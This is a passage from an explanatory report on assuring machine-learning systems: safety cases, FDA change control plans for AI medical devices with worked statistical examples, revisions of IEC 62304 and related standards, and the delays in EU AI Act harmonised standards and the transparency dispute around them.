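The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined that safety case in the Nimrod Review of 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left many hazards open or unassessed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

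The same thing could happen with a learned component. A maker that has already decided to release a car can collect favourable test results and arrange them beneath the claim that it is safe. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw up the diagrams to document decisions they have already made. A long driving record can also encourage complacency, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did.

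Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was badly done, and that a fixed list of requirements can also turn into paperwork. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, easier to understand and closer to the people who operate the equipment. Independent review is another common remedy, and UL 4600 requires it. But according to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without properly checking it. An assessor therefore needs enough time, expertise and freedom to refuse approval, as well as formal independence.

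Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the writers of a safety case to look for reasons it might be wrong, called defeaters. For the airport signs, one defeater might be that no recorded approach included a sign partly covered by snow. The writers have to answer it with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also limits an argument to five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or supporting it with a calculation, which makes gaps easier to find.

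The search for defeaters has no obvious end. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, found that Assurance 2.0 lacked a standard way to check that a case covers every relevant claim and objection. They propose templates that take the maker through each phase of development under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The templates may prompt a team to ask about snow, but a team that wants approval can still fill them in with weak objections that it knows how to answer. Data from service are harder to manipulate in this way, because a log that records a missed sign contradicts the maker's claim whether or not the team thought of snow.

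## Medical devices whose models change after approval

A log of a model's mistakes in service gives the maker a reason to retrain it. For a medical device, this creates a legal problem, because a regulator authorises one version based on how it performed in tests, and a retrained model may give a different answer for any image. But a model that isn't retrained can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, doctors change how they treat a disease, and the mix of patients shifts. Engineers call this data drift.

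In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before releasing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2024 the FDA authorised 168 machine-learning devices after a median review of 162 days, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). About 95 percent of them went through the 510(k) process, which is for products substantially equivalent to one already on the market. With a 162-day review, a company that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had decided on the last one.

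### How a change plan works

The FDA proposed a way around this delay in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). An application to sell or modify a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later release those changes without seeking permission again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

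In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might retrain the model on new data to improve its accuracy, accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the model to a group of patients within the population it already serves. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. The maker also explains how often it expects to release updates and whether every hospital will get the same version. Unlike EASA, the FDA will consider models that update themselves in service, and it suggests that their makers set firm limits on these updates.

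The modification protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of the update. The maker has to keep the test images away from the engineers who develop the model. The maker also states which results the new version must achieve and how it will tell users about the change. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the original device with versions that each include one change, then considers the changes' combined effect and how they affect one another. For example, retraining the model for a new scanner could undo an earlier improvement for children.

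The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with imaginary devices:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | A claim that the model can predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion analyser for family doctors | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
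| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, tested as agreed | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

A reference standard is the method for deciding the right answer for each patient. The ventilator maker had listed its change in the plan but could not use the agreed reference standard, so it could not release the update without review. If a maker ignores its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell and the FDA can have it seized.

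The law also requires a competitor that bases its own 510(k) notification on the device to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker has since changed under the plan. If the FDA clears a changed version through a later submission, competitors can use that version for comparison too.

### A retrained classifier, group by group

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers for the performance limits in its examples, but expects a real plan to give specific figures whenever possible. The figures below are illustrative.

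Suppose the original model finds 90 percent of misplaced tubes. The maker plans to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. It promises to release the new version only if it is 95 percent confident that sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes the model finds, is at least 85 percent in each of three age groups. An approximate lower limit for the true sensitivity is

p − 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

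where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of misplaced tubes in the test images. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence.

| Patients | Misplaced tubes | Found | Measured sensitivity | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 400 | 368 | 92% | 89.8% | Pass |
| 65 to 79 | 200 | 182 | 91% | 87.7% | Pass |
| 80 and over | 50 | 45 | 90% | 83.0% | Fail |
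| All | 650 | 595 | 91.5% | 89.7% | Pass |

The model fails for the oldest group. It found 90 percent of their misplaced tubes, but 50 cases are too few to rule out a sensitivity below 85 percent. It would pass easily if the plan set a limit only for all patients together.

With the same measured sensitivity, 98 cases would be enough. But a model whose true sensitivity is 90 percent will score lower than that in about half of all tests, so a maker who collected only 98 cases would have roughly an even chance of failing. The maker needs about 220 cases for an 80 percent chance of passing. If one X-ray in 50 shows a misplaced tube, finding that many cases takes about 11,000 X-rays of people aged 80 or over. Even then, if each of the three groups has an independent 80 percent chance of passing, all three will pass only about half the time. Separate limits for each group protect patients whose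 poor results an average would hide, but they are expensive to test, and a maker has an incentive to set them low or leave them out.

The maker can't repeat the test until the model passes. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 85 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing one test, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The FDA allows a repeat only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. It also asks how the maker will check that higher sensitivity has not caused too many false alarms.

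Small losses can also add up over several updates. If each version is allowed to be 3 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90 to 75 percent. The FDA therefore wants each new version compared with both the original and the previous one.

### One update made under a plan

The program Fibresolve helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

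The first version uses only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program falls back on the first version. The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (share of patients without the disease correctly cleared) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

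The rise in sensitivity amounts to three more patients, 37 instead of 34, and could easily be due to chance. But the plan only required the maker to show that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse on either measure. Sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed.

A margin of 10 points is wide for a program that finds 41 percent of cases. A new version with a true sensitivity of 32 percent would have been within the margin, although the maker would have struggled to prove it with only 83 patients. The plan also called for comparisons within patient groups to confirm that the new version was no worse for them. The published comparisons are exploratory, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues warn against treating any single difference between groups as reliable. Among patients whose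 lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases.

The maker had also tested the first version on these 300 patients. Reusing their data makes the comparison between versions more precise, because both are tested on the same cases, and costs far less than a new clinical study. But the patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. The test therefore shows that the update did little harm on old scans, but it provides much less evidence of how either version performs on current scanners and patients. Keeping up with changes in scanners and patients is one of the main reasons to allow updates.

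### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have taken up the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). For 72 percent of the plans, they could find all four elements they looked for, including a list of changes and a protocol for testing them.

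The earlier study of devices authorised in 2024 found plans in 28 of 168, or 16.7 percent. The two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, 2023 and 2025 together would have had only 15 plans, although use should have grown after the FDA published its final guidance. The researchers may have listed devices differently or disagreed about what counted as a plan, but by either count more than four in five devices had none.

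Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers remain. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, suggests some likely ones in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). A plan takes extra work before the maker has earned anything from the device and can delay the launch. IMDRF suggests that makers worried about this could submit the plan with their first change instead. Some countries may not accept plans, and those that do may disagree about which changes need permission, so a maker that sells worldwide could have different versions in different countries.

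The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the maker defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, and that the Act's concept of a "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law.

### The second edition of IEC 62304

Makers with a change plan still need their ordinary software process. IMDRF expects them to carry out the planned changes under their quality system and in line with standards such as IEC 62304, which the IEC has been trying for years to revise.

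The first attempt at a second edition of IEC 62304 ended around the turn of 2022, when the draft was marked "withdrawn". In the Jama Software webinar *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, one of 73 experts on the present project, blames a lack of agreement among the main parties. The first attempt produced a design specification of two or three pages, which a majority of national committees accepted, though not all of them like it. The drafters are reluctant to depart from it in case the work stops again.

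The draft second edition of IEC 62304 replaces the three safety classes with two levels of process rigour. Level I replaces class A, and level II replaces classes B and C, according to *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), a summary by the testing and certification organisation NSF. Kaestner expects some architectural planning at both levels, which would be new for class A software. He leaves open whether fewer levels will make the standard simpler to use.

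The draft widens the scope from medical device software to "health software", which would include fitness apps. It can't oblige the makers of those apps to follow standards written for medical devices, so it drops the firm requirement to manage risk under ISO 14971. The Johner Institute wonders whether notified bodies will accept another method from a medical device maker.

For AI, the draft requires makers to plan a development lifecycle with its own phases, but little else. Jama Software describes the small role of AI as a deliberate choice, which is consistent with the drafters' view that IEC 62304 should govern the process and leave product requirements to other standards. The draft would also require makers to control every item they need to recreate the software, such as the source code and the compiler. This general change could matter more for learned components than the AI clause,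 because for a neural network those items should include the training data and the initial weights, as Gariel and colleagues found for aircraft.

The IEC circulated a committee draft in 2025 and received almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks but no final draft until 2028, which could delay publication until 2029. As of December 2026, manufacturers therefore still use the 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment.

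### New documents on risk, data and the lifecycle

Other committees have moved faster by issuing documents that rank below a full standard. ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, explains how to apply the existing risk management standard, ISO 14971, to machine learning, and adds no new process. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) singles out a table that lists hazards, the harm each could cause, and possible controls. The table's 15 rows include biased data, models that have memorised their training examples, and users who trust the device too much.

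The document also distinguishes retraining from continuous learning, and says the maker's risk plan should cover what triggers retraining, how often to check for drift and when to go back to an earlier version. But NSF's reviewer finds that it names problems such as test sample size and the threshold for detecting drift without explaining how to solve them, so a maker could follow every clause and still have no basis for choosing 85 percent over 75.

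ISO/TS 24971-2 excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The reviewer considers this exclusion hard to apply, because such models also meet the document's definition of a machine-learning model. For instance, a maker might restrict a language model to choosing between "urgent" and "not urgent", so that it works as an ordinary classifier. The maker would have to decide whether the document applies and justify that decision in its risk file.

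IEC PAS 63621, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (March 2026), covers the data used to train and test a device's model, from planning and collection through labelling and checking to retirement. Both device makers and outside firms that supply data can use it. It describes 17 qualities of data, including completeness and how well the data represent the patients, and also covers how long a dataset remains valid. A maker that set an expiry date for its test data would eventually have to justify testing on old scans, such as those from 2005. The IEC left requirements for particular kinds of device to other standards. It will withdraw the document automatically after four years.

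*Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft that the regulators' forum IMDRF released in April, has the widest scope. It is neither regulation nor guidance, and it follows a device through eight steps, from planning to withdrawal from use. Much of it concerns what happens once people start using the device. Doctors may come to rely on a model too heavily, tire of checking its answers or lose skills they no longer practise. IMDRF warns that these problems can take time to develop and may not appear in tests.

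The IMDRF draft also covers devices built on another company's general-purpose model, including large language models. The device maker should find out how often the supplier updates the model and how long the supplier will support it. A change plan is of limited use here because the device maker can't describe and test a change in advance if the supplier has not yet decided on it. The device maker needs a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

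### Limits on results and rules for reaching them

A change plan combines an outcome requirement, such as a minimum sensitivity, with process requirements for the data, the retraining and the tests. Without the process requirements, engineers could reach the minimum sensitivity by training the model on the test images. A maker could also follow the process and keep perfect records of a model that misses half the cases if the plan set no minimum. The ventilator example shows why the FDA insists on both, since a good result means little if the maker has changed how it decides the right answers.

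The law also requires the FDA to refuse a plan for a device that needs full premarket approval if the maker's manufacturing controls do not meet the agency's quality rules. Since February 2026 those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes.

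The combination is sound, but the new standards mainly add to the process half. IMDRF wants the limits in a change plan to be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful, and leaves the maker to propose them. It has good reason not to set one figure for all devices, because acceptable performance, according to the IMDRF lifecycle draft, depends on how serious the disease is, whether a later check would catch an error, and whether the output is acted on automatically. For example, a program that reorders a radiologist's queue can be allowed more errors than a program that controls an insulin pump.

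A single type of device could still have minimum figures, so that makers and reviewers would not have to negotiate them each time. These would also help outsiders, who often can't see how well a device performs. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 29 percent had public summaries that gave both sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5 percent reported the race or ethnicity of the test patients. A hospital that never learned a device's original accuracy in each group can hardly check whether an update has preserved it.

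### Recalls and drift

Evidence about what happens after approval comes mostly from recalls. A study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 linked 60 of them, about 6 percent, to 182 recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's note *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by functions that were delayed or lost. The software vendor IntuitionLabs cites a similar rate, 5.8 percent, from a review of 691 devices. The two sets probably overlap, so the second figure adds little independent support.

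About 43 percent of the recalls in the larger study came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many of the problems were already there when the FDA reviewed the device, in which case better testing before approval would have helped more than easier updates afterwards. The figure probably exaggerates the share of early recalls, though, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one.

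Recall counts are a poor measure of drift, because a maker recalls a device when someone notices a problem, and a slow loss of accuracy is hard to notice. Suppose a hospital takes 500 of the chest X-rays in the earlier example each month, and ten of them show a misplaced tube. If the model's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, it misses two tubes a month instead of one, and the hospital would need about half a year of records to distinguish this from chance. If twenty such hospitals pooled their records, they would see misses rise from 20 to 40 a month and could detect the change almost at once.

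*From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting drift once they are in use. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks whether the maker has a plan to monitor performance in real use and, if not, why none is needed, which leaves room for a device without such monitoring.

Monitoring also depends on someone learning the right answer. In the feeding tube example, a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so the hospital can find the model's misses. Fibresolve's maker has a harder task. In its test group, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so a decline in accuracy could go unnoticed for seven months. The program is also meant to spare some patients a surgical biopsy, but biopsies and other surgical samples helped establish the right answer for 95 percent of the test patients. When a patient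 avoids a biopsy because of the program, the maker has weaker evidence about whether the program was right.

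## Why standards arrive late

The second edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, may not appear until 2029, 23 years after the first. Few safety standards take that long, but several others have taken most of a decade.

| Standard | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne software, DO-178B to DO-178C | December 1992 | December 2011 | 19 years |
| Medical software, IEC 62304, first to second edition | 2006 | Perhaps 2029 | 23 years |
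| Software for industry, IEC 61508 | Draft in November 1991 | Publication in 1998 and 2000 | 7 to 9 years |
| Machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324 | Committee formed in 2019 | Still a draft in December 2026 | 7 years so far |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Commission's request in May 2023 | First standard gains legal effect in October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Cars that cause harm without a fault, ISO 21448 | Publicly available specification in 2019 | Full standard in 2022 | 3 years |

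The rows for DO-178 and IEC 62304 show the time between editions, including years when nobody was working on a revision. RTCA and EUROCAE spent about six years drafting DO-178C, twice as long as they had hoped.

The standards lag, the time between a technology's use and the publication of a standard that fits it, is usually longer than the time spent drafting the standard. ISO and the IEC published their basic vocabulary for AI in 2022, shortly before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. Their members approved an amendment on generative AI only in late 2025, according to the December 2025 issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*.

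### From proposal to publication

ISO and the European bodies take a full standard through much the same stages. ISO normally allows about three years between approving a proposal and publishing the standard.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National standards bodies vote on whether to start | 3 months | Too few of them offer experts |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | Often a year or more | Disagreement about scope, or too few contributions |
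| Committee draft | The committee comments, and the group answers | 2 to 4 months a round, plus the answers | Hundreds of comments, or a second round |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote, and anyone can comment through them | 12 weeks, often after 2 months of translation | Comments that require a rewrite |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the text | 8 weeks | Rarely a problem if the enquiry went well |
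| Publication | Editors prepare the final text | 1 to 2 months | Administrative backlogs |
| Legal review, for harmonised standards | The European Commission checks the text and cites it in the Official Journal | Several months | A mismatch with the law |

The votes and comment periods have fixed lengths that add up to less than a year, so most of a three-year project, and nearly all of any overrun, is spent writing the text and answering comments. A working group has to consider each comment, and a member who disagrees with the answer can ask the group to reconsider. ETUC reported that in December 2025 the European group on AI risk management was finishing its review of more than 400 such requests. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would fill 33 two-hour meetings.

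Even a draft that everyone supports can take a year to gain legal effect. The same working group agreed unanimously on EN 18286, a standard for quality management at companies that provide AI systems, on 14 October 2025. The public enquiry ended on 22 January 2026. The standard was out by July, and the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

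### The missing standards for the AI Act

EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act. The Act relies on such standards to turn broad duties, such as managing risks and using suitable data, into requirements a maker can check.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The Act was still being negotiated, and Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's proposal before the final text was published in July 2024. The committee then had nine months to match the standards to the law.

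In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that they had found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in June. Parliament's note gives the new deadline as August 2025, but *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides by the committee's secretariat for national officials, gives it as August 2026. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline whichever date is correct.

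On 30 September 2025 the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects unconnected with the Commission's request, according to the November issue of ETUC's newsletter. In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed the two bodies to skip the final vote on a draft if the enquiry result was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* called the package exceptional and temporary, and set the last quarter of 2026 as the target.

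A month later the Commission proposed that companies have to follow the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council adopted the resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 29 May 2026. It cites the late standards as one reason for postponing the rules. The rules for uses such as recruitment, education and biometrics will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

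The table compares the committee's plans from late 2025 with what happened. The later positions come from Parliament's note and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards authorities issued in July.

| Subject | Plan in late 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry to end on 22 January | Published by July, cited in October |
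| Risk management | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 | German enquiry from September to November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry to start on 23 January | Split into three parts, unpublished in October |
| Assessing conformity | Enquiry to start by February | Unpublished in October |
| Cybersecurity | Comments resolved by the end of January | Unpublished in October |
| Datasets, and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | Unpublished in October |

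The new dates already leave little time for the risk management standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026, but the public in Germany could comment on it only from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took about nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in August 2027, leaving makers less than four months to apply it before the first high-risk rules take effect. That pace may be optimistic, because EN 18286 had unanimous support in its working group.

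### What held the drafts up

The people involved disagree on the main cause of the delays. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that they were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee's secretariat cited the novelty of the standards, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard.

The need for consensus can delay a standard for years, even when there is plenty of settled practice to write down. Engineers have understood cement for far longer than neural networks, yet Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, notes that the revision of the European cement standard, EN 197-1, had taken more than a decade. The first attempt at a second edition of IEC 62304 also failed for lack of agreement about ordinary software.

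In standards work, consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes a significant part of the text. It does not require unanimity, but a determined minority can keep a point open for months, and larger committees have more such minorities. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

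A committee of that size can still be short of expertise. Standards bodies do not usually pay the experts, so they have to fit the work around their jobs. People who understand both neural networks and European product law are also in demand elsewhere. The secretariat asked national bodies to support their newly appointed experts, and the French standards body began preparing training material for them. In December 2025 the group working on datasets was still appealing for contributions.

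Long projects are particularly hard on small organisations. The EU funds four bodies to represent small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups in standardisation. According to the European Commission, they share about €4.2 million a year for work on every subject from toys to AI. The Commission says they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills in standardisation. The environmental group seems only to monitor the AI work.

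It is less clear that limited participation slows the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, provides the convenor of the working group that was first to finish a standard, EN 18286. The bigger risk is probably that people who took no part will raise serious objections at the enquiry, when changes take more work, or will not accept the result.

Disagreement about who dominates the committee adds to that risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that large technology companies are overrepresented. The Commission replies that, in a survey of the committee, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. Neither claim settles the matter, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and a head count does not show who had time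 to write the text.

The law also ruled out saving time by adopting an existing international standard. ISO and the IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in 2023, but the Commission found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the two differ fundamentally in purpose and in how they define risk. ISO's management standards relate risk to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The committee therefore had to write its own standard, EN 18286.

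Other drafts had trouble meeting the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and compliance should be objectively verifiable through reproducible tests. Requirements should preferably apply to the product rather than to the maker's skills or resources. The seam test for a teddy bear meets all of these conditions, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a dataset represents the people on whom a model will be used.

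The Commission is therefore asking for precise, product-based tests that engineers have not yet agreed on. Smith similarly says that the Act requires standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The committee can let the maker choose a method and risk rejection for being vague, or it can specify a method that few people have tried. A legal objection can lead to extensive rewriting, as it did with the cybersecurity draft. The Commission reviewed that draft in late 2025 and asked for so many improvements that the drafters began what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting.

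This difficulty probably accounts for much of the delay to the standards on data, bias and robustness. It applies less to EN 18286, which covers how a company organises its work and could draw on decades of experience with quality management. That may be one reason why EN 18286, which specifies the least about how a model must behave, was the first AI standard to take effect under the Act.

### Whether waiting does any good

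A committee that waits can avoid requiring a method that turns out to be useless. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki thought that counting the neurons activated by tests might serve the same purpose as structural coverage. If a committee had required this count at the time, car makers would have bought tools and trained staff to raise their scores without knowing whether a higher score made a pedestrian detector safer. After that investment, they would also have had a reason to oppose removing the requirement.

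Rules can outlast the technology they were written for. Engineers still argue about whether the entry in IEC 61508 that advises against AI for fault correction applies to modern neural networks. A bad rule does more harm in Europe, because a product that meets a cited standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers, even if the standard prescribes a poor test.

The history of DO-178 supports publishing early and revising often instead. RTCA replaced each of the two flawed early versions within seven years, and by 1992 it knew from experience which parts makers could not follow. It then did not revise the standard for 19 years, and the outdated text discouraged makers from using mathematical proof. Publishing early does little lasting harm if the committee reliably corrects its mistakes, but few committees can promise to do so.

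Waiting for standards also costs manufacturers money. Until 2025, no harmonised standard covered certain cybersecurity duties that EU law places on radio equipment, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment, according to Smith. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones.

Who else a late standard harms depends on what the law allows in the meantime. Delay is much easier to defend in aviation, where an aircraft maker cannot fly a neural network in a critical function until a regulator approves it. While ARP6983/ED-324 remains a draft, the main harm is that useful systems go unused. Under the AI Act, late standards led legislators to postpone companies' duties while the companies went on selling the systems those duties cover. A job applicant whom a recruitment program unfairly rejects in 2027 may lack protections that the original Act would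 have provided from August 2026.

Some parts of a standard don't have to wait for research. Engineers already agree that a maker should keep test data out of training, record which data each model was trained on, and log errors once the software is in use. A committee could require these steps now and leave the disputed measures of robustness or completeness for a later edition.

### Faster routes and their costs

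Publicly available specifications allow this kind of early start. ISO 21448 began as one, and ISO/PAS 8800 may likewise become a full standard. Because of the six-year limit, a committee must revisit the text, which is a sensible safeguard in a young field. But fewer people have agreed to such a document, and it cannot give a maker the presumption of conformity, which EU law reserves for European standards that the Commission has requested and cited.

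JTC 21's small drafting group was meant to speed up work on those European standards. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note from the law firm CMS, says that the fast-tracked drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took their objections into account. CEN and CENELEC also kept the public enquiry and a round of comments in the working groups.

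Skipping the final vote can leave known flaws in a published standard. According to CEN-CENELEC, if a draft passes the enquiry and goes straight to publication, the committee will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. Suppose a hospital points out at the enquiry that a test for bias ignores patients with rare diseases. The published standard could still contain the flawed test, and a maker could rely on it until the revision appeared. The Commission's officials might catch the problem in their legal review, but they check the text against the law and would not necessarily notice a medical gap.

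Skipping the vote also saves little time. The vote lasts eight weeks, and preparing for it may take a few more months, but the drafts were already more than a year late when they reached the enquiry. A small drafting group has a better chance of helping because drafting is the slow part. But by October 2026, a year after the boards asked for such a group, none of the standards on trustworthiness, datasets or bias had appeared.

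Like the toy regulation, the AI Act allows the Commission to bypass the committee and write "common specifications" itself. Hundreds of experts would no longer have to reach consensus, and an institution that answers to Parliament would be responsible for the text. But the Commission would need many of the same scarce experts, and companies might find the result hard to apply. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which can help a maker understand its duties but gives no presumption of conformity.

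The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice, but according to Parliament's note, this differs from a harmonised standard because following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes its drafts early and writes the final text itself. It asked for ideas on its AI risk management framework in July 2021, released two full drafts in 2022 and published the final version in January 2023, about 18 months after it began. Anyone could read the drafts without belonging to a committee or paying for a copy. NIST could work quickly because it had to consider the comments but did not need the commenters' agreement. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so companies also had less reason to fight over the wording.

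In 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", early texts that it develops in public and then offers to standards bodies. A committee that starts from one may save months on its first working draft. It still has to reach consensus, and experts from other countries may object to starting from an American text if NIST has already made the main choices.

JTC 21 also has a stopgap, a planned technical report on what companies can expect from the coming standards. ETUC said in December 2025 that the report was meant to help if the standards were late, and expected the enquiry in early 2026. In July 2026 the report was still on Luxembourg's list of unfinished documents.

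### Who may see the work

People outside the committee struggle to find out why a draft is late. CEN and CENELEC do not normally release working documents, and under their code of conduct participants should not reveal who said what, or who the speaker works for, without consent. Even the Commission says it can see only which national standards body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It relied partly on the Court of Justice's March 2024 judgment on public access to harmonised standards. The group argued that if people have a right to read a standard because it is part of EU law, the process that produces it should be open too.

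The Commission reads the judgment more narrowly. A standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so in the Commission's view drafts and minutes are not yet part of EU law and the ruling does not cover them. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs.

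The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president on 30 April 2026. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court ruled only on finished standards and took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's reading is therefore possible, but the judgment does not establish it.

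In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on the request.

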